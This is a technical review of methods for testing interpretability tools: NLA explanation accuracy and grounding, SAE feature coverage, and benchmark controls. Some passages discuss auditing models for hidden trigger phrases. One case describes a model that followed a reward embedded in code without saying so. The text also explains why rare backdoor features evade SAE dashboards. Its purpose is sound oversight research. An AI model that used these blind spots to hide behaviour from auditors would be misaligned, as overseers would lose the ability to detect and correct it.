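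Zhang and Turner offer two possible reasons for the high FVE. One is that a few true words account for most of it, which would make most of each description padding. Even when asked for implausible descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the part of an explanation about the final token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA they trained on only that part of Claude's descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. The other possibility is that the false claims carry information because they vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood for recipes and another for legal documents, the reconstructor can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, but only the reconstructor would be able to interpret the descriptions this way.

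The experiment used one small and fairly old model, and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training set-up for it, so its 7.6% may not be typical. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, and far more of its claims were plausible, although the models and judges differed. An implausible start might also have less effect on a larger model with more training.

Even so, one example is enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true claims. A dashboard that displayed FVE as a confidence score beside each explanation would mislead its users. FVE may still help a team follow a single training run. Denamganaï points out that the proof allows for a correlation between reconstruction and readability among the NLAs that training normally produces, but a team would have to measure that correlation for its own NLA before relying on it.

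### True claims and grounded claims

A claim can also be true without having come from the activation. The verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, so once it recognises that a text is about Cornell, it could add that the university is in New York State. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studies this problem by distinguishing whether a claim is true from whether it is grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

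The test for grounding changes one claim to a false alternative or another value and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The score is

*r* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. Suppose *c* is 0.50 and the cosine is 0.92, which gives *r* = 0.84. If changing "Cornell" to "Yale" lowers the cosine to 0.91, *r* falls to 0.82. With a threshold of 0.05, this drop of 0.02 is too small for the claim to count as grounded. There are four possible results:

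| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The claim is right, and the reconstruction depends on it | The reconstruction depends on wording that is false, as it would in a private code |
| **Not grounded** | The claim is right, but changing it makes little difference | The claim is an invention that costs the NLA nothing |

Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations reconstructed the activations well, with an average *r* of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded (1.6 to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a known topic in the activation only 28% of the time. As a very rough correction, dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, which is still a small share.

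Paraphrasing the explanations had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking their content words severely degraded it. Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor relies on the gist of an explanation. Many of the specific facts were also hard to detect in the activations, even with classifiers trained to find them. The NLA may therefore have been adding details that it could not have obtained from the activations.

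False but grounded claims appeared most clearly in a second experiment. Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace descriptions made from templates, so the correct word for every blank was known in advance. In all five standard runs, the NLA developed private codes. For example, it might write "red" whenever the activation represented "blue", and the reconstructor would learn to decode "red" as "blue". One code used a statement about a blank that the model had not yet reached, so the statement could not have described anything in the activation.

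A tester can detect such codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that never trained with the verbaliser. When Dingeto did this, the share of grounded claims in the coded blanks fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Denamganaï made a similar swap with released NLAs for two larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor was no worse than the original at distinguishing true accounts from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Private codes therefore don't seem to be the main reason the released NLAs are hard to rely on.

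Even a true, grounded claim may describe something the model represents but doesn't use, such as the colour of the car in the Pando benchmark.

### What a reader can rule out

An explanation with some false claims might still help a reader choose between rival accounts of what happened. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 chatbot conversations for each of the two models. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then produced up to eight rival accounts from each by changing one or two claims, such as by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge read the NLA's explanation and picked the account it best supported.

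Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversations and calculated

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the average share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. The floor is the score with the wrong explanations, and the gain is the improvement over the floor as a share of the largest improvement possible. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. With a judge that read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

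The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the same judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations. A reader could probably tell that a conversation was about intellectual property rather than cooking, but often couldn't tell whether it was about trademarks or copyright.

The explanations could be true and still produce a low gain, because each one described a single activation near the end of a conversation and may have left out the point on which the accounts differed. The near-perfect result from reading the conversation is partly due to the test's design, since a judge with access to the conversation had already removed any rival accounts it couldn't reject.

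In another test, Denamganaï checked whether explanations revealed that a hint had caused a model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint and again without it, and Denamganaï compared the answers. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. But a simple classifier trained on the activations could often detect when the hint had affected the answer, with AUROC scores between 0.72 and 0.87. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that NLAs did poorly on a similar test because activations may contain little of this information, but in Denamganaï's test the activations contained some that the explanations left out. Denamganaï read explanations at only one position, so explanations at other positions might have mentioned the hint.

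### Rewarding true claims

If reconstruction doesn't require true claims, an obvious remedy is to reward them directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for 50 extra rounds with a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text so far and with four continuations written by the model under study, then gave it a score *s* from 1 to 9. The total reward was

reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4

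A score of 9 from the judge added 0.0213 to the reward, and a score of 1 subtracted the same amount. This was enough for the judge's scores to account for about half the variation in the total reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLAs became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests.

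When Bazzani and Mossing applied a penalty for false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. For the Korean-language event, the resulting NLA described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", but didn't name Berkeley, Loyola or Cornell. All of its claims about themes were right, so its accuracy would be high, but a reader would learn little. With just 50 rounds of the factuality reward at the end of training, Opus's average vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

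Accuracy can fall when explanations become more specific. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) scores vagueness and invented details separately. Training on conversations made the oracle's claims more specific, but its score for invented details got worse at first. The researchers attribute this to the oracle making more claims that could be wrong. A team that reports accuracy should therefore also report how many themes, entities and details each explanation contains.

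Lek and colleagues warn that rewarding claims that match the text could also steer explanations away from information found only in the activations.

Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction task by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. Under the usual reward, an explanation earns credit only if it changes the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it to east or west is informative, but those two directions cancel out, just as all four do, so it earns no credit. With Flow-NLA, if the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the same explanation rules out north and leaves east as the best guess, so it earns a reward. On three open models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, though it still doesn't require any claim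 to be true.

Dingeto tried rewarding the NLA for making grounded claims. Its reward went up, but a separate check found no increase in grounded claims, because the NLA had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences.

Dingeto had more success by changing the model under study. Extra training kept chosen facts easy to read from the model's activations, so a simple classifier could check an NLA's claims about them. On Pythia-160M, the classifier ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and only when the auditor's organisation can train the model.

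### Claims that the text can't settle

No passage can confirm or refute a claim that a model is suspicious of its user. Denamganaï quotes WorkspaceBench, another test of NLAs, on how to treat such claims when the checkable ones are mostly false: "we put low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims".

That is a sensible starting point, since the same verbaliser writes both kinds of claim and its training never separates them. But the two error rates could differ in either direction. Claims about the model might be more accurate, because a general attitude is more like a theme than a name or quotation, and NLAs are better at themes. The activation may also contain the attitude but not the name.

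There are also reasons to expect claims about the model's thoughts to be less accurate than checkable claims. For the first stage of training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'", a prompt they say "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser therefore learned to write fluent descriptions of a model's thoughts from guesses by Claude, which never saw an activation. Rewarding factual claims could widen the gap in accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewarded nor penalised uncheckable claims, so accuracy on checkable claims could rise while accuracy on uncheckable ones stayed the same. After such training, accuracy on checkable claims would no longer be a fair estimate of accuracy on claims about the model's thoughts.

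A tester can sometimes check these claims by deriving a prediction from them and testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They edited the explanation to describe a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and used the intended rhyme about half the time.

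In a harder case, the prompt asked for an odd number but contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and altered the activation to match, Opus gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by promoting the right word. The researchers take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what Opus believed about the reward.

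Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice, but not that it has to be a belief. The edit would have the same effect if the state represented the prompt's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. To distinguish a belief from a record of the prompt, a tester could keep the reward code and add a credible note that it no longer applies. If the explanations still described even numbers as rewarded when Opus had gone back to choosing odd ones, they would probably be describing the prompt.

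## Measuring what the dashboard leaves out

Tests of labels and claims check whether the dashboard's existing explanations are right, so they can't reveal a feature the dashboard doesn't explain. Coverage also depends on how many things need explaining, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

There may be no single correct count of a model's features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. How many San Francisco features the model has depends on how finely one divides the subject. Multidimensional features are even harder to count. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah points out that such a feature contains infinitely many directions,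 each with its own meaning. If the days of the week form a circle, for example, one direction might represent midnight on Tuesday.

### Four kinds of coverage

Researchers use "coverage" for at least four different shares:

| Share of | Calculation | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Correctly explained features / all features | Judging whether the dashboard could miss something entirely |
| Firings | Firings of correctly explained features / all firings | Judging how much of an ordinary conversation the dashboard explains |
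| Activation variance | Variance that the explained latents rebuild / total variance | Comparing dictionaries trained on the same layer |
| Behaviour preserved | Performance with only the explained parts, from 0 (all parts removed) to 1 (the full model) | Checking whether the explained parts are enough for a task |

Calculating the shares of features and firings requires a complete list of features, so a tester can do it only where somebody planted all the features. Researchers report variance and behaviour for real models because these measures don't require such a list.

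SynthSAEBench, with its 16,384 planted features, shows how far apart the first two can be. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE can cover at most 4,096 / 16,384 = 25% of the features. Its share of firings can be higher, because some features fire much more often than others. Suppose a feature's firing rate is proportional to one over the square root of its rank. The rates of the *K* most common features then add up to roughly 2√*K* times a constant, so their share of the firings of all *N* features is

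2√*K* / 2√*N* = √(*K* / *N*) = √(4,096 / 16,384) = 0.5

An SAE that found exactly the 4,096 most common features would cover half of all firings. To cover 90% of firings, it would need 81% of the features, or about 13,300 latents.

The result depends on how steeply the firing rates fall. If they were proportional to one over the rank, as word frequencies roughly are, the same 4,096 features would account for 87% of firings. SynthSAEBench rescales the rates to fit a chosen range, so its result falls in between. About 25 of the 34 features active at a time, or 74%, are among the 4,096 most common. In all three cases, those 4,096 make up 25% of the features.

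An SAE can score perfectly on the benchmark's main metrics while missing three quarters of the features. Chanin built a reference SAE from the true directions and firings of the first 4,096 features. It scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1, although the other 12,288 features have no latent. Both scores are averages over the latents, so they measure accuracy but not coverage.

Trained SAEs can also find far fewer features than they have room for, as Korznikov and colleagues showed.

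### Recall by frequency

A tester can estimate coverage in a real model by planting features at several frequencies and strengths. For each feature, the tester picks a random direction and a topic that appears in text at the required frequency, then adds the direction to the model's activation wherever the topic appears. The dashboard team trains an SAE on the altered activations and labels its latents without knowing which features were planted. A planted feature counts as found if a latent matches its direction and that latent's label names its topic. The tester has to plant the features before the SAE is trained, since an SAE can't learn a direction absent from its training data.

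The table shows invented results for 100 plants of each kind:

| Plant fires once in | Weak plants found | Strong plants found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 93 | 100 |
| 10,000 tokens | 71 | 98 |
| 100,000 tokens | 22 | 64 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1 | 6 |

Overall recall is 455 / 800, or 57%, but this figure depends on the tester having planted equal numbers of each kind. Recall for the model's own features would be much lower if most of them are rare, so the tester should report every cell.

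Even the perfect score for strong, common plants leaves room for misses. If the dashboard misses a share *m* of such features, the chance that it finds all *n* randomly chosen plants is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *m* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting the two equal gives

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Even if the dashboard finds all 100 planted features, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering this limit to 1% requires finding all of 300 planted features in each cell of the table. The limit applies only to features that resemble the planted ones. A feature that the model developed in training might have several dimensions or overlap with related features, which could make it harder to find than a random direction.

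Templeton and colleagues estimated recall from lists of concepts that the model knows, without planting anything. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

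They then did the same for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents, meaning those that still fired after training. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so a concept had an even chance at a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of having one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

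A list of concepts is a practical denominator for measuring coverage, but it has two weaknesses. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A dashboard that shows one label at a time would not show that concept, even though the SAE kept the information. A list also leaves out concepts nobody thought to include, such as a model's hidden goals.

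### Why rare features matter

Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million live latents included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered individual coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, Claude would have at least a hundred times as many features. Olah suggests that rare features could be the vast majority, and that researchers may never be able to find those below a certain frequency.

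Olah also considers these features less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable for explaining a typical conversation, but auditors often look for behaviour that appears only in unusual situations, such as after a secret trigger phrase. A feature for that phrase would be extremely rare in ordinary text.

SAE training gives little reason to learn such a feature. Suppose 34 features of equal strength are active on a typical token, in directions nearly at right angles. Leaving out 1,000 features that each fire once in a million tokens would then increase the unexplained variance by about

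1,000 / (34 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.003%

of the total. A dictionary could gain more by representing one common feature slightly better.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in experiments on synthetic data. SAEs recovered fewer features as the number of planted features grew or as they fired more unevenly. Even when all features fired equally often, the average cosine between TopK latents and the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288, which is close to chance. The paper's own method, ConSDL, works out the best feature strengths for each activation separately, and it achieved near-perfect recovery in all 16 settings. This shows that features the SAEs missed could be found, though ConSDL takes more compute to train and the researchers haven't tried it on models with billions of parameters.

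Low recall makes a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trigger, and the dashboard shows no sign of one. If the dashboard finds 64% of such features, as for the strong plants that fire once in 100,000 tokens, the chance of a trigger falls to

(0.10 × 0.36) / (0.10 × 0.36 + 0.90) = 3.8%

If it finds only 6%, the chance is still 9.5%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing.

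Rare features are also hard to test once someone has found them. Anthropic's researchers wanted to measure how reliably four latents fired when their concepts were present, so they had Claude search 160,000 passages for each concept. Claude found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. Klotz and colleagues had a similar problem with birds that have purple underparts, which appeared in none of the four pictures they retrieved for that attribute.

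### Overlap between training runs

Without a list of features, researchers can train a second SAE from a different random seed and check whether it finds the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by the directions that detect each latent and once by the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. For a smaller model, Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE after nine runs.

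The 30% overlap could overstate coverage, because some features are easier to find than others. The two would be equal if every run found each feature with the same probability, independently of other runs, and every latent matched a real feature. But suppose each run has a 90% chance of finding any feature in one half of the full set and a 10% chance for the other half. A run would find 50% of the features on average and two runs would both find 41%, so the overlap would be 0.41 / 0.50 = 82%, far above the 50% coverage.

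Overlap between SAEs can also understate how much content they share. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the others. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. Two SAEs might therefore have low overlap because they describe the same region with different sets of directions, not because either is missing content.

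The share of latents that count as matched also depends on the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The two pairings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% of latents also met the 0.7 threshold for both cosines.

Overlap is more useful for finding particular omissions. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent's label scored 0.865 on detection, but its alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A user of the second SAE would probably never have seen that label. The omissions can include features that auditors care about. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared Templeton and colleagues' safety-related latents across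 two dictionary sizes and found related latents in the largest SAE for only seven of the 22 from the smallest. One reader judged which latents were related, so the exact number means little.

High overlap suggests good coverage but doesn't prove it. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. However, two runs can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as merging the same pair of features or missing the same rare ones.

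### What reconstruction error can reveal

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct contains whatever the SAE has lost. The size of that part limits the missing variance but not the number of missing features. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, and the unexplained portion, up to 35%, could contain any number of rare features.

Some of the error may not come from missing features, so treating it all as missing features could mix two kinds of error. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation. The other half seemed to contain fewer features the SAE had not learned. A larger dictionary would therefore probably find more features in the predictable half, while the other half may come from the way SAEs work.

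### What preserved behaviour can reveal

Researchers can also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how well it still predicts text. The usual score is loss recovered, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) defines so that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%:

loss recovered = (*L*(zeros) − *L*(SAE)) / (*L*(zeros) − *L*(model))

*L* is the model's loss in each condition. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.35 with the SAE. Loss recovered is then 6.65 / 7.0 = 95%, even though the 0.35 rise in loss means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 30% on average (e^−0.35 ≈ 0.70). Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reasonable SAE scores well by comparison.

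Preserving a model's behaviour doesn't require a particular set of features. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens recovered nearly as much loss as those trained on 500 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 17% and 29% of latents, respectively, met the strict test for a match with the 500-million-token run.

Loss recovered also tests only the latents, not their labels. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, proposes two stricter tests, one of which checks the labels. In that test, a simulator predicts each latent's activation from its label and the text, and the tester replaces the model's real activations with these predictions. If the model still works, the labels contain the necessary information.

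Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on one layer of a language model in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using a transcoder. The model's loss rose about as much as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros, so relative to that baseline, the labels preserved almost none of the behaviour. They got similar results with an SAE.

This result is much worse than the one from Tigges and colleagues, whose written descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. Paulo and Belrose simulated a whole layer at once, which lets small errors add up. If a layer has 32,768 latents and each label wrongly predicts a firing on 0.1% of tokens, about 33 latents will be wrongly active on each token, on average. Labels that are accurate enough for a reader may therefore be useless for replacing the layer.

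The essay's test for circuit diagrams is causal scrubbing. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs, choosing swaps that should not affect performance if the diagram is right. If performance drops, the diagram is wrong or incomplete. According to the essay, the strongest tests of this kind give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Researchers therefore use weaker ones, such as replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activation. OpenAI researchers have found circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons that pass this weaker test, but in models they trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

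A failed test proves that something is missing from the explanation, but a pass covers only the inputs tested. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A trigger phrase that appears in one prompt in a million could easily be absent from all of them, and the explained parts would then preserve 100% of the behaviour on those prompts without including the trigger. One commenter on the essay objects that a complete explanation would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model, which they consider unattainable. They also mention self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed part. This can make an important part look unnecessary, so even the score on the tested inputs may be too high.

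### When the dashboard may decline to explain

To see how much coverage a dashboard loses by leaving doubtful explanations blank, a tester can sort explanations by the dashboard's own confidence and calculate accuracy and coverage at several cut-offs. In this invented example, 1,000 latents fall into four equal groups, from most to least confident, with 240, 200, 150 and 70 correct labels:

| Labels shown | Correct | Accuracy | Coverage of latents |
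|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 240 | 96% | 24% |
| 500 | 440 | 88% | 44% |
| 750 | 590 | 79% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 660 | 66% | 66% |

The best cut-off depends on how much harm a false label does. If a correct label is worth *B* and a false one costs *C*, showing a label with probability *p* of being right is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A researcher browsing for ideas might weigh the harm of a false label and the benefit of a correct one equally, and show any label with more than a 50% chance of being right, which means the first three groups. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold rises to 75% and only the first two groups qualify. If it is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 91% and only the first group qualifies. These thresholds require confidence scores that match the real error rates, which the team has to check on labels already known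 to be right or wrong.

The coverage in the table is a share of the latents. Coverage of the model's features is lower still, because some features have no latent. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds, labels had an average detection score of 0.72, and a quarter of them scored above 0.8. If an SAE could match at most 25% of a model's features, a dashboard that showed only the latents in that top quarter would cover at most 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the features.

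The blanks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Paulo and Belrose found that latents present in fewer runs tended to have lower-scoring labels, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired less often. A cut-off based on label scores could therefore withhold labels mostly from rare latents, including the ones an auditor most needs. The tester can check for this by calculating accuracy and coverage separately for each range of firing rates. The dashboard should distinguish latents whose labels the team has withheld from those nobody has tried to explain, because an auditor can examine the first group by hand.

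## Checking the test with controls, repeated runs and error bars

The scores behind accuracy and coverage figures can come out the same on every run and still measure the wrong thing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers who simplify a model of a complicated system often check whether the simplified version can predict its own future. A version that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, because its future is always zero. It passed the check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for technical reasons. Repeating the check would give the same result, even though the all-zero version contains no information about any of the systems.

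A tester can look for faults like this by scoring answers of known quality. A sound test should meet four conditions:

1. A perfect answer gets the highest score.
2. A destroyed answer, such as a dictionary of random directions, gets the lowest.
3. Repeated runs on the same answer give nearly the same score.
4. Between the two extremes, the score rises with quality.

In May 2026, Chanin applied these checks to SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin also wanted each score to rise as an SAE trains, to differ between SAEs by more than its own noise, and to rank SAEs in the same order when someone changes a minor setting. The audit covered six tests:

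- **Sparse probing** finds the few latents that best separate texts with some property, such as being in French, from other texts. It measures how well a simple classifier does with those latents alone.
- **sae-probes** does the same with 113 sets of texts instead of five.
- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example texts in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
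- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and measures how much less this harms the recognition of other professions.
- **Label scoring** applies the detection test to automatically written labels.
- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same.

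### Noise between runs

Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation *s*, then two SAEs tested once each must differ by about four times *s* before the difference is reliable at 95% confidence:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

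| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Label scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The standard setting for both SCR and TPP switches off ten latents. At that setting, the smallest reliable difference for TPP is larger than the score itself. Label scoring is much steadier, but each run used 1,000 latents, far more than most teams would check by hand.

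These figures leave out the variation between training runs. When Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of the seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. The latents also change between runs, especially in large dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a match in a second run for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, but for only 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768. To show that one kind of SAE gives better labels than another, a team should therefore train each kind several times.

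### Perfect and destroyed dictionaries

To see whether the scores track quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where the planted features are known. The audit included 35 SAEs, from five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. It also had the reference SAE with perfect MCC and F1, which Chanin calls the oracle, and three degraded SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions. Chanin rewrote sparse probing, SCR and TPP to use planted features. For example, a probing question might be whether feature 1,347 is active.

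The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the score and the MCC put the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
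| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting, TPP had no correlation with quality. With ten latents, SCR scored the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although its results otherwise look respectable. A team using SCR to guide its work could therefore find all the right features and see its score fall. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma, the SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents both fell during training, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

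Sparse probing did best of the three, but it saturated. Probes using 16 latents from nearly every trained SAE were over 99% accurate on questions about single features, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test could therefore identify bad SAEs, but not distinguish decent ones from good ones. Questions that combined two or three features were more useful, with a correlation of 0.87.

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version kept the part that decides when each latent fires but shuffled the directions that rebuild the activation, so each latent had another latent's direction. The other version had random weights throughout, with the firing threshold adjusted to keep about as many latents active as before.

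| SAE | Sparse probing | Label scoring | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the latents' directions did not change the label score, because the score depends only on when a latent fires. The list of promoted words on a feature page, such as the one for the Star Wars latent, comes from the latent's direction, so the label score would stay the same even if every list on a dashboard belonged to the wrong latent.

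The random SAE has learned nothing but still gets a label score of 0.694, so the baseline for this test is 0.694 rather than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The intact SAE's score of 0.790 is only 31% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score (0.096 / 0.306).

Both damaged SAEs scored near zero on SCR and TPP, as they should, so a tester who used only damaged SAEs as controls would have approved two tests that fail the other checks. TPP's success is doubtful, because its score fell by 0.042 and the standard deviation for the intact SAE was 0.029.

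The audit leaves an important gap for dashboards because Chanin couldn't compare label scores with known quality. Synthetic features have no text for a label to describe. Chanin also couldn't check RAVEL this way, since it needs a language model to edit. The results for the other tests may also depend on the synthetic data. SCR's correlation at its standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of SynthSAEBench, although Chanin trained only five SAEs on each new variant. A test that passes every check on synthetic data could still fail on a language model.

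A tester can partly fill the gap for labels by inventing a latent that fires only on the names of the days of the week and giving it a label that describes this exactly. A judge with this label should score close to 1. If the judge scores only 0.85, the shortfall comes from the judge or the choice of passages. A real label that scores 0.85 might then be as good as the test can measure.

### SAEs with random parts

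Korznikov and colleagues had shown in synthetic tests that SAEs can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most of the features. They also tested SAEs on language models, where nobody can count the features an SAE recovers. They therefore checked whether ordinary SAEs score better than SAEs that could hardly have learned the right features.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the directions that rebuild the activation. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE with restrictions on one part or the other:

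- With a **frozen decoder**, the rebuilding directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- With a **frozen encoder**, random directions determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns the firing threshold and the rebuilding directions.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the rebuilding directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

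The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. The causal editing results are RAVEL scores.

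| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

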